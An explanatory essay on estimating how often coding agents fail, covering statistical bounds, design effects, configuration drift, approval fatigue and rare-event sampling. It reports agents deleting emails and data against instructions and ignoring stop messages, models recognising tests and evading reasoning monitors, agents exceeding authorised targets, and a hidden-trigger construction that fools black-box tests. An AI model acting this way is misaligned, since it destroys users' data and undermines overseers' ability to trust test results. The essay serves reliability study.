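A coding agent is in some ways easier to test than an aircraft's control system. The owner of a server doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and copies of an agent cost far less. A developer could test for a failure rate of one in 10,000 within days by running 29,956 clean-up jobs in parallel on copied folders. At a dollar a run, this would cost about $30,000, while testing for a rate of one in a billion would cost about $3 billion.

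A low failure rate matters more to a provider than to any single owner. If a provider's customers start ten million runs a day and one run in 10,000 deletes something important, about a thousand customers lose data every day, while most of the others have clean records. The provider doesn't need the rule of three, because if customers report the failures, it can count them and estimate the rate directly.

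### How past safety can justify a little more exposure

A car can't drive 275 million miles before it is allowed on the road, because it has to be on the road to drive them. Companies therefore start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues, who study software reliability at City, University of London, show how far a clean record can justify expanding the fleet. They calculate the probability of getting through a limited further period without an accident, rather than seeking a guarantee about the failure rate.

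Their simplest argument starts from a probability P₀ that the system has no dangerous fault and so will never cause an accident. P₀ is based on evidence gathered before operation, such as careful design, verification and testing. With probability 1 − P₀, the system has such a fault, and its failure rate is unknown.

An ordinary Bayesian calculation would now require a full prior for that unknown rate, which nobody can really justify. The team instead uses conservative Bayesian inference. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes the method, it considers every prior that fits what the assessor does know and adopts the one that gives the most pessimistic result. Here, that prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q, and the chance of m more clean runs after n is

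P(m more clean) = [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − q)ⁿ]

with q chosen to make the result as low as possible. The worst q is a compromise. A very high rate would probably have shown itself already, and a very low one would do little damage in the period ahead.

Suppose the owner was 90% sure from the start that the agent would never delete a needed file, has seen twenty clean nights, and wants to run it for a hundred more. The worst q is then about 1.8% per night. An agent with that failure rate would have a 69% chance of getting through the first twenty nights and an 84% chance of failing in the next hundred. The formula then gives at least about a 94% chance that the next hundred nights are clean, however the owner's remaining 10% of doubt is spread across possible failure rates.

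The result depends only on P₀ and the ratio of future runs to past ones. Bishop and colleagues tabulate the P₀ an assessor needs for a given level of confidence.

| Future runs as a multiple of past clean runs | P₀ needed for 95% confidence in no failure | P₀ needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (one night after 25) | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 (four nights after 20) | 50% | 86% |
| 1 (20 nights after 20) | 82% | 96% |
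| 5 (100 nights after 20) | 92% | 98% |
| 100 (2,000 nights after 20) | 95% | 99% |

For short extensions, the record supplies much of the confidence. After 25 clean nights, an owner who started with only a 7% belief that the agent was faultless can be 95% confident about one more. For long extensions, almost all the confidence has to come from P₀. For the owner who was 90% sure, the guaranteed figure for the next thousand nights is 91%, hardly more than the starting belief. The calculation with the uniform distribution gave 99.5% from the same starting belief. Most of that optimism came from an assumption about how a faulty agent behaves, which the twenty nights had barely tested.

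The permitted exposure grows as clean runs accumulate, which is why the team calls the process bootstrapping. In one of their examples, a developer has 80% prior confidence that a car's accident rate is very low, and wants 90% confidence that the test fleet will have no accidents. The developer may then plan for three times the past exposure. One car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. If there have been no accidents in these 13 vehicle-months, the developer may plan for another 39 vehicle-months, which would take nine cars a little over four months.

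A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than one of constant size. If P₀ supports five times the past exposure, a constant fleet with one clean year behind it can run for five more years. If vehicles join at a steady rate, the same allowance lasts only about a year and a half. An owner who keeps installing the agent on more servers would face the same reduction.

The method's result is only as reliable as the value chosen for P₀, and developers have badly misjudged their software before. Early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop and colleagues think a failure rate of exactly zero is plausible only for very simple systems, such as a monitor that brakes when a car approaches an obstacle too fast. An ordinary program that blocks deletions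 outside a fixed list might qualify, but a language model that samples its tokens does not, because sampling can produce any token.

For complex systems, the team replaces "never fails" with "fails so rarely that it makes no difference over the period in question". An owner might be 80% confident that an agent fails less than once in a million runs, which would add at most 0.1% to the risk over a thousand nights. But the owner needs grounds for that confidence other than the twenty nights, and those grounds must be stronger the further ahead the owner looks.

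A single accident also invalidates the argument, because the confidence rests on the belief that the system is practically faultless. The assessor then has to start again by other methods. In Kaur's comparison, one failure in a long series only changes the odds. This difference comes from the starting assumptions, and an owner who expects an occasional failure should use a method that allows for some.

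In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a system failed but not the type of failure, such as whether a safety monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even if the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An agent's owner who writes down only "failed" or "fine" each morning is keeping this kind of record.

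Finally, both the system and its use have to stay the same. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to winter. They expect this condition to be met by a machine with a fixed task in a factory or mine, but not by consumer cars whose makers keep changing the software. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) offers a way to carry some evidence over, but the assessor must state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. Someone who uses a hosted model may not know that it has changed.

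## What if the next run is not like the earlier ones?

The confidence bounds for a clean record assume that past runs were independent and that the next run will happen under the same conditions. Code generation often breaks both assumptions. When runs are not independent, three hundred clean ones can provide only about as much evidence as six independent ones. And if the agent has changed since, twenty clean nights can be evidence about a version the owner no longer has.

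### Three hundred runs on three tasks

A developer copies three folders and runs a clean-up agent 100 times on each. All 300 runs are clean. If the runs were independent, the developer could rule out failure rates above 1%. But after 99 clean runs on one folder, another clean run on it adds little information. The developer has learned a lot about how the agent handles these three folders, but that is very little evidence of how it would handle a different one.

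Statisticians who plan surveys have the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages. They correct for it with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same task. Each run shares its task with m − 1 others, and each of those adds ρ to the factor. A repeat is as informative as a new task when ρ is 0 and adds nothing when ρ is 1, because all runs on a task then end the same way. An agent that fails 55% of the time on 18% of tasks, and never on the rest, has an average failure rate of about 10% and a ρ of about 0.5.

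With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. Dividing 300 by 50.5 gives 5.9, so the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as six independent ones. Six clean runs do not rule out failure rates of up to about 40%. The table shows how much evidence 300 runs provide if the developer divides them differently.

| Tasks × runs per task | Independent runs they are worth if ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 |
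|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 28 | 6 |
| 30 × 10 | 158 | 55 |
| 100 × 3 | 250 | 150 |
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 300 |

The 40% figure is approximate, because the design effect describes averages and a clean record is a special case. The exact bound depends on how the failure rate varies between tasks. With ρ at 0.5, it is about 46% if some tasks are dangerous and the rest perfectly safe, and about 19% if the rates follow a smooth curve (a beta distribution), both far above 1%. A developer can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because estimating a correlation between failures requires some failures. They have to use a value from similar tests or assume a pessimistic one.

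Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much results vary on one task. A hundred clean runs on a folder show that the agent fails on that folder less than about 3% of the time. To learn how often it fails across all the folders it will be used on, the developer needs to test more folders. The best use of 300 runs is to run the agent once on each of 300 folders.

The server's owner has a milder version of the same problem, because most files in the temporary folder are still there the next night. If this gave the results of any two nights a correlation of 0.2, twenty nights would provide about as much evidence as four independent ones.

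Agents' failures can also depend on one another. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often both fail. If two agents each overlook 1% of dangerous commands, both would overlook one in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but one in 200 if the second overlooked half of those the first did.

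### A record belongs to a configuration

Even a long series of independent runs is evidence only about the system that produced it. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. After a change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, the affected parts need a new test because the old evidence may no longer be valid. The change can also be outside the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, even though no single component has failed.

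The owner's request has stayed the same for twenty nights, but other parts of the setup may have changed. People install programs that write new kinds of files to the temporary folder, and an update to the harness can rewrite the model's standing instructions. In the notation Q = Aᵣ(D, Ξ), r stays constant while A and D change.

The spring 2026 complaints about Claude Code are an example. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the harness. These changes did not affect customers who called the models directly.

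| In effect (2026) | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Medium reasoning effort replaced high effort as the default | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to April 20 | A new standing instruction limited the length of replies | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

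Anthropic had tested all three. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by the company's staff. The length limit went through weeks of internal testing, but the drop appeared only when the team later ran a broader set of evaluations.

Customers had little chance of noticing such changes. Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, but an owner who runs the agent from a scheduler may never see that message. Fortune (2026) reported complaints that the company had not been candid about what it changed. Random variation between runs also hides a change. Anthropic writes that it had trouble at first distinguishing users' reports from the normal variation in feedback. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's success rate has fallen from 80% to 77%, an owner would need about 2,900 runs before the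 change and another 2,900 after it.

Suppose the server's owner ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 and default settings every night from April 1 to April 20. The agent worked with medium effort for six nights, with high effort for nine, and with high effort and the length limit for four. On the last night, it worked with high effort and without the limit. Only ten of the twenty nights match the settings of night twenty-one, and ten clean nights give a bound of 26%, compared with 14% for twenty.

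Discarding the other ten nights is too strict if the changes had no bearing on which files the agent deletes. A less drastic approach is to allow for the chance that something has become worse since the record began:

P(failure tonight) = (1 − c)p + cp′

where c is the probability of a harmful change, p the failure rate before it and p′ the rate after it. After 300 clean nights, an owner with a uniform prior puts p at 0.33%. If there is a 2% chance that an update has just raised the failure rate to 20%, tonight's risk is 0.72%. More than half of that comes from the possible change, and further clean nights before an update would not reduce that part. The relevant experience is the number of updates the owner has been through, which is much smaller than the number of nights. Twelve harmless updates leave open that up to 22% of updates are harmful.

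### A practice inbox and a real one

Conditions can also change without any update. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the alignment director at Meta AI, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her real email inbox after using it for weeks on a small practice inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she agreed.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a run exceeds the limit, the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and in her account, which Willison (2026) quotes, the instruction to wait was lost as a result. The agent began clearing out old mail and continued even after Yue sent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) adds that she had to shut it down at the computer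 it was running on. That entry records only an attempt to delete emails, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent did delete them.

The practice inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so Yue's weeks of successful runs never tested the conditions under which the agent failed, and more weeks on the same inbox would not have tested them either. A coding agent can run into the same problem as a project grows, because it reads more files and reaches its context limit sooner. The wording of the request doesn't protect against this, because the model may be working from a summary that omits part of it.

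### What people do after a clean record

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success on the practice inbox had made her overconfident. As her case shows, people respond to a series of successful runs by giving the agent more access, setting it larger tasks and checking it less, which changes the conditions under which the earlier runs succeeded.

Anthropic measured part of this in a February 2026 study of Claude Code users. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports a share of over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Growing trust may not fully explain the increase. Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*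 (2026), a reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that some of the increase may come from users adjusting those settings to their preferences.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June, 5% of active users of the command-line version let the agent run any shell command without asking. Another 43% let it run any code in a language such as Python without asking, which gives it nearly the same access. The share of users with such standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

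Users who still get permission requests approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check.

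The decline from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous commands that reviewers catch makes little difference, because they caught so few to begin with. If 20 runs in 10,000 contain a dangerous command, about 17 of the commands get through at first and 19 later. But a careful owner who starts by catching 90% of bad scripts and slips to 50% will have five times as many failures from the same agent.

Supervised runs are evidence about the agent and its supervisor together. Suppose the agent writes a dangerous script on 2% of nights, and the owner reads every script and catches nine out of ten dangerous ones. Damage then occurs on 0.2% of nights, so twenty nights without damage are likely. If the owner stops reading the scripts because of this record, the rate rises to 2%. To estimate how the agent would do alone, the owner should count every script they stopped as a failure.

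*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same tendency in professional code review. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that coding agents had proposed to public software projects over about seven months. The reviewers approved 30.1% of proposals in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenths, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

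Approval may have risen because the agents got better. All of them received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They think habituation fits better, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, and careful reviewers with well-founded trust would have kept inspecting as closely. But reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to comment on, which weakens this argument. Other checks make some alternative explanations less likely. The proposals did not get smaller, and approval of human programmers' work fell in the same projects. The approval rate also followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which steady improvement in the agents would not easily explain. The study is good evidence that experienced reviewers approve more of what agents write, but only suggestive evidence that they approve more bad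 code.

Experience may make people better supervisors in other ways. Blockchain News reports that in Anthropic's February study, new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so people seem to move from giving permission in advance to watching and stepping in, which could well be the better use of their attention. In the August figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

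A person can step in only if they are watching and the harm is slow enough to stop. The server's owner is asleep when the script runs. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds, and Yue was watching her agent but could not stop it by message.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Even thorough testing before anyone relies on an agent may not show how it will behave in ordinary use, because models sometimes recognise signs of a test and behave differently. Tests often look artificial, and everything in them is input to the model. For example, a test folder may hold five files with tidy names where a real one holds thousands.

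OpenAI looks for signs that a model knows it is being tested in the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, where it may discuss how it will be graded. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

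This affects how far a perfect test result can be trusted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September announcement of the preceding model, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its section on the limits of such tests. The card now warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI asks readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the findings on whether the model recognises tests, and the limits of monitoring.

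More test runs do not correct this kind of error. If an agent oversteps in 1% of real runs but in 0.01% of runs that look like tests, 10,000 test runs will produce about one failure, and running more will only make the developer's estimate of the 0.01% rate more precise.

### Conditions that tests rarely contain

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how badly such a test can mislead. A black-box test is one in which the tester sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. Srivastava imagines two systems that behave identically except under some hidden condition, the trigger, in which one of them does harm. The trigger has a probability of at most ε in each test and at least δ in each real use, and L is the difference in average harm between the two systems when it occurs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs m tests, drawn at random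 from the available test cases, and estimates how much harm the system will do in use. For at least one of the two systems, the average error of that estimate is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that none of the m tests contains the trigger. In that case, both systems give the same results, so the tester has to make the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by δL, so an estimate midway between them is off by δL/2 for each system. The proof's bound is looser by another factor of two, so the formula has 1/4 instead of the 1/2 from this simpler argument.

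In the clean-up job, the trigger could be a spreadsheet in the temporary folder. One agent leaves spreadsheets alone and the other always deletes them. If one test folder in 1,000 contains a spreadsheet, 100 tests have a 90% chance of including none, so the developer usually can't tell the agents apart. If the real folder contains one on every tenth night, the agents' failure rates in use are 0% and 10%. The formula gives an average error of at least 2.3 percentage points. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing a trigger this rare at least once.

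The theorem is about the worst case. Srivastava constructs the harmful system to prove it, and states that the result does not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. The two systems must also behave identically whenever the trigger is absent. A real agent that deletes spreadsheets would probably be careless with other documents too, and an attentive tester might notice. This version of the result also applies only to tests drawn at random. A developer who thinks of spreadsheets can put one in every test folder, but cannot do the same for conditions that nobody has thought of.

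The trigger can be something other than the model recognising a test. One of Srivastava's examples is abusive language, which may be rare in a language model's tests but common among some of its users. Taking test cases from actual use reduces the problem because it brings ε closer to δ.

The owner's twenty nights have an advantage over any laboratory test, because they took place on the real disk, with its real clutter, and didn't look like an evaluation. A condition that occurs one night in ten had an 88% chance of turning up at least once in that time, but the chance was about 5% for one that occurs one night a year, such as the closing of the accounts.

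## Can rare failures be estimated before they happen?

Rare failures can be estimated to some extent before they happen. Repeating ordinary runs until something goes wrong can take thousands of runs per failure, so researchers instead extrapolate from the riskiest requests, alter a model so that it fails more often and correct for the alteration, or build test conditions in which failure is likely. In many experiments the estimates have come within a factor of ten of the true value, but most of those experiments tested for harmful text, and very few tested code.

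### What a clean run leaves out

A clean night looks the same in a failure count whether the agent's chance of failing was 10% or one in a billion. The model's token probabilities give more information. In the clean-up script, the token that omits the age limit has a probability of 0.00012. An owner who can see the token probabilities can read that number from one run, but would need about 25,000 clean runs to rule out a higher rate by counting failures.

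*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model writes a particular word. For each run, the method adds up the probability that the word comes next at each position until it first appears. The average of these sums over many runs estimates the probability that the word appears at all, and even runs without the word contribute to it. For the rarest words, with probabilities of a few in a billion, the standard error was about 1%.

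This shortcut works only when the failure is a single known token. An agent can delete the wrong file in many ways, most of them using ordinary tokens, so someone usually has to generate complete outputs and judge them.

Testing one output per prompt can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models and used another model to judge the answers. With one answer per request and no random sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request sampled at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

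Mistakes by the judge can inflate such figures. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, those errors alone would make 63% of requests appear to have produced a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for Olmo's answers, but the 74.0% may still be somewhat too high.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a request as the probability that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For a coding agent, the request would include the folder it works on. Most requests have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. As people send more requests, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise, and the team found that it does so in a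 regular way.

To see the regularity, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let Q(n) be the score that only one request in n reaches. For large n, the relationship is close to a straight line:

−ln n = a Q(n) + b

The team fits a and b to the ten highest scores in a test and extends the line to larger numbers of requests. This method draws on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to the theory, the largest values from very different distributions tend towards one of three shapes. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues offer reasons to expect that shape but no proof, so the case for assuming it depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

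Suppose a developer tests the clean-up agent on 1,000 folders and finds that one folder in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Going from one folder in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third.

| Number of folders | Failure probability of the worst one |
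|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Running the agent once on each of the 1,000 test folders would almost certainly have produced no failures. Yet according to the forecast, 100,000 folders would probably include one on which the agent fails about once in 60 runs.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated requests for information about 19 dangerous substances and sent them to four Anthropic models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the requests rather than a line to the top ten, were too low 72% of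 the time.

The average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by much more on average. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test requests to about 20 with 1,000.

An owner may care more about the probability that at least one of many runs fails, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk. Their forecasts of this risk, made from 1,000 requests, were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the log-normal method.

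Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any text, but real failures take many forms. In a smaller experiment, the team drew 100 or 500 answers to each request and counted those that contained a telltale word. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but this approach needs behaviour common enough to show up in a few hundred answers. Running the clean-up agent 500 times on each of 1,000 folders would take half a million runs, and a folder with a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would most likely still show no failures.

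### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling can measure such small probabilities with fewer runs. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of a model so that it gives harmful answers more often. They draw k answers from the altered copy and weight each by how likely the original was to write it, relative to the copy:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the original model writes answer xᵢ, and q(xᵢ) is the probability that the altered copy does. Each is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The last factor, h(xᵢ), is 1 if the judge calls the answer a failure and 0 if not.

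Suppose an altered copy of a model leaves the age limit out of 24% of clean-up scripts, while the original model does so in 0.012%. Each script without a limit then has a weight of 0.00012/0.24, or 0.0005. If 120 of 500 scripts from the copy lack the limit, the estimate is 120 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.00012, which matches the original model's rate. The count would typically vary by about ten scripts, giving an error of 8%. The original model would probably produce no such script in 500 runs, and estimating its rate to the same precision by counting failures would take about 1.3 million runs.

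Real savings are much smaller, because a failure can happen in many ways and no alteration makes them all more common by the same factor. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request. That check is weak at such low rates, because one failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with true rates from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

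The main danger is a type of failure that the altered copy produces much less often than the original model. Suppose the original model also writes a wrong folder path in 0.2% of scripts, but the altered copy does so only once in 100,000. An estimate from 500 scripts will almost certainly include no wrong path and come out at about 0.012%, nearly eighteen times too low. In about one in 200 such estimates, a wrong path will appear, and its weight of 200 will raise the estimate to about 40%.

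The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over all attempts, but nearly every individual attempt makes failure look less likely than it is. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples may give no sign of this problem. The weights can look stable because they include none from the failures that the sampling missed.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested Angell's method on three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 samples, the method's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. In the worst case, it estimated a failure rate of 0.57%, while 10,000 plain samples gave 0.25%. The method is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000, but not to compare two similar models.

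The method was less accurate when the definition of failure changed after sampling. On a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples. The error rose from 3% to 58% because the altered model had rarely written the kinds of stories that the new definition added. Similarly, an owner who tests for file deletion and later decides that overwriting a file is also a failure might have to sample again.

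Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses only the original model. The model writes many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals while software copies the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure and drops some of the others. The software adjusts the weights so that the total probability stays the same. For example, a partial answer with a weight of 1/100 might become ten copies, each with a weight of 1/1,000. On the same three types of request, this method reduced the errors to 14%, 16% and 26%.

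The method needs fewer samples only if it can recognise early which answers are likely to fail. In a test on an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that judged partial answers only by how toxic they already were needed more than twice as many.

Each of these estimates applies to one exact request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 requests 25 times each without changing the meaning. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated rate of harmful answers rose from 1 in 5,000 to 45% with the worst rewording. A rate measured on one folder may likewise be far off for the next. The team combined importance sampling with extreme value theory to predict the worst rates among 70% of the reworded requests from estimates for the other 30%, and the predictions were fairly accurate.

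### When the input is the rare part

An agent may fail because it is working in an unusual folder rather than because of unlucky sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a very simple version of this case. They estimated how often tiny models, with one to four layers, would choose a particular next token when given random tokens as input. The models ran at temperature zero, so all the randomness came from the input. Three of the eight kinds of input used tokens from Python code.

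Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true frequency of each output token. They chose tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would usually miss such a token in that many runs.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates. It searches for inputs that trigger the token and weights them. The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute its scores. One version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial ones. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling.

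Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because, unlike importance sampling, it can work even when nobody can find a failing input. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work by estimating the probability that a model's activations fall in regions that lead to a rare output.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a single unwanted token is easy to filter out. The failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions. Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by asking a second model whether the code contains bugs, but they did not try it.

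### Building the dangerous conditions

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they look like. Agent developers do much of this exploration by deliberately making conditions difficult.

One way to estimate rare failures is to make the agent's tools malfunction deliberately. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies to agents a practice that became known through Netflix, whose engineers caused failures in live systems to check that the rest kept working. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a command or report that a program is not installed. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) adds replies with the wrong content or format. An owner could use such faults to test whether the clean-up agent stops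 when a directory listing arrives incomplete or deletes files anyway.

Another way is to make the files themselves misleading. In one type of task in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a coding agent has to delete an irrelevant file from a project. Some agents removed the wrong file without checking which files the rest of the program used. On the benchmark's coding tasks, agents made unintended changes to existing code in up to 59.33% of cases. The layout of Qu's folder with the only copy of the passwords makes the same kind of mistake easy.

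The testers chose how often the trap appears, so these percentages are not failure rates in real use. A stress test measures how often the agent fails when the trap is present, and the owner has to multiply that figure by how often the trap occurs in real use. Suppose the owner puts a payroll spreadsheet into 50 copied folders and the agent deletes it in five of them, or 10%. If such a spreadsheet turns up on one real night in 5,000, it adds 0.002 percentage points to the failure rate.

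The owner can measure how often the condition occurs without running the agent. An ordinary program could search a year of nightly backups for spreadsheets in the temporary folder. If it found none in 365 independent nights, the rule of three would put the frequency below 0.8%. Even an agent that deleted every spreadsheet in that folder would then delete one on fewer than 0.8% of nights. The twenty clean nights only put the failure rate below 13.9%, though that limit covers failures of every kind.

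This calculation is importance sampling done by hand, with the folders altered instead of the model. It has the same weakness, since it omits any condition that nobody thought to build. Artificial faults can also be harsher or cruder than real ones. Researchers have begun to examine whether fault-injection tests of agents are valid evidence, and *SSCBench* (2026) is a benchmark for this question.

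### How much of this works for coding agents

Few published studies apply importance sampling or tail forecasting to coding agents. Yang and colleagues come closest in their aims, starting from the worry that an agent might delete a live database, but their experiments measured how often two small models wrote particular words or profanity in texts of at most 50 tokens. On the smaller model, 128 samples typically put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, even for words with a probability below one in ten million. They note that testing the method on realistic failures would require reliable reference probabilities, which are hard to obtain.

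Long runs are a serious obstacle because the weight of an output is a product with one factor for every token. If the altered model makes each token of a failing run 1% less likely, the run's weight is about 1.65 after 50 tokens and over 500 million after 2,000. An agent can easily write 2,000 tokens in a night. The results of its commands do not change the weight, because the computer responds the same way to either model. Angell and colleagues give a formula for exchanges with several turns, but they tested only single answers from models that do not reason before answering.

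Importance sampling also requires access to the model. Someone who rents a model from a large provider can't alter it and often can't see its token probabilities, but the provider can do both. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, ran their forecasts on Anthropic's models.

Some failures are easier to judge in code than in text. An ordinary program can compare the disk before and after a run and list every missing file, while whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. A hidden vulnerability is much harder to judge than a missing file. In either case, someone has to know roughly what the failure looks like before they can make it happen more often.

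It may not be worth using any of these methods for the owner's agent. Yang and colleagues compared the computation needed to estimate an event with a probability of 0.26%, close to the agent's 0.2%. Plain sampling needed 1,156 runs to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Importance sampling needed only 96 runs, but training the altered model brought its total computation to about 60 times that of plain sampling. For this type of event, importance sampling took less computation only when the probability fell below a point somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the owner would do better to copy a few thousand varied folders and run the agent once on each.

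## How does testing a stochastic generator differ from testing ordinary software?

Programmers usually run each test of ordinary software once after a change and move on if it passes. Ziftci and Cavalcanti, two engineers at Google, describe the underlying assumption that a test of unchanged code in an unchanged configuration either always passes or always fails. That assumption does not hold for code generators, so anyone who tests one has to decide how many runs to make and how many failures to accept.

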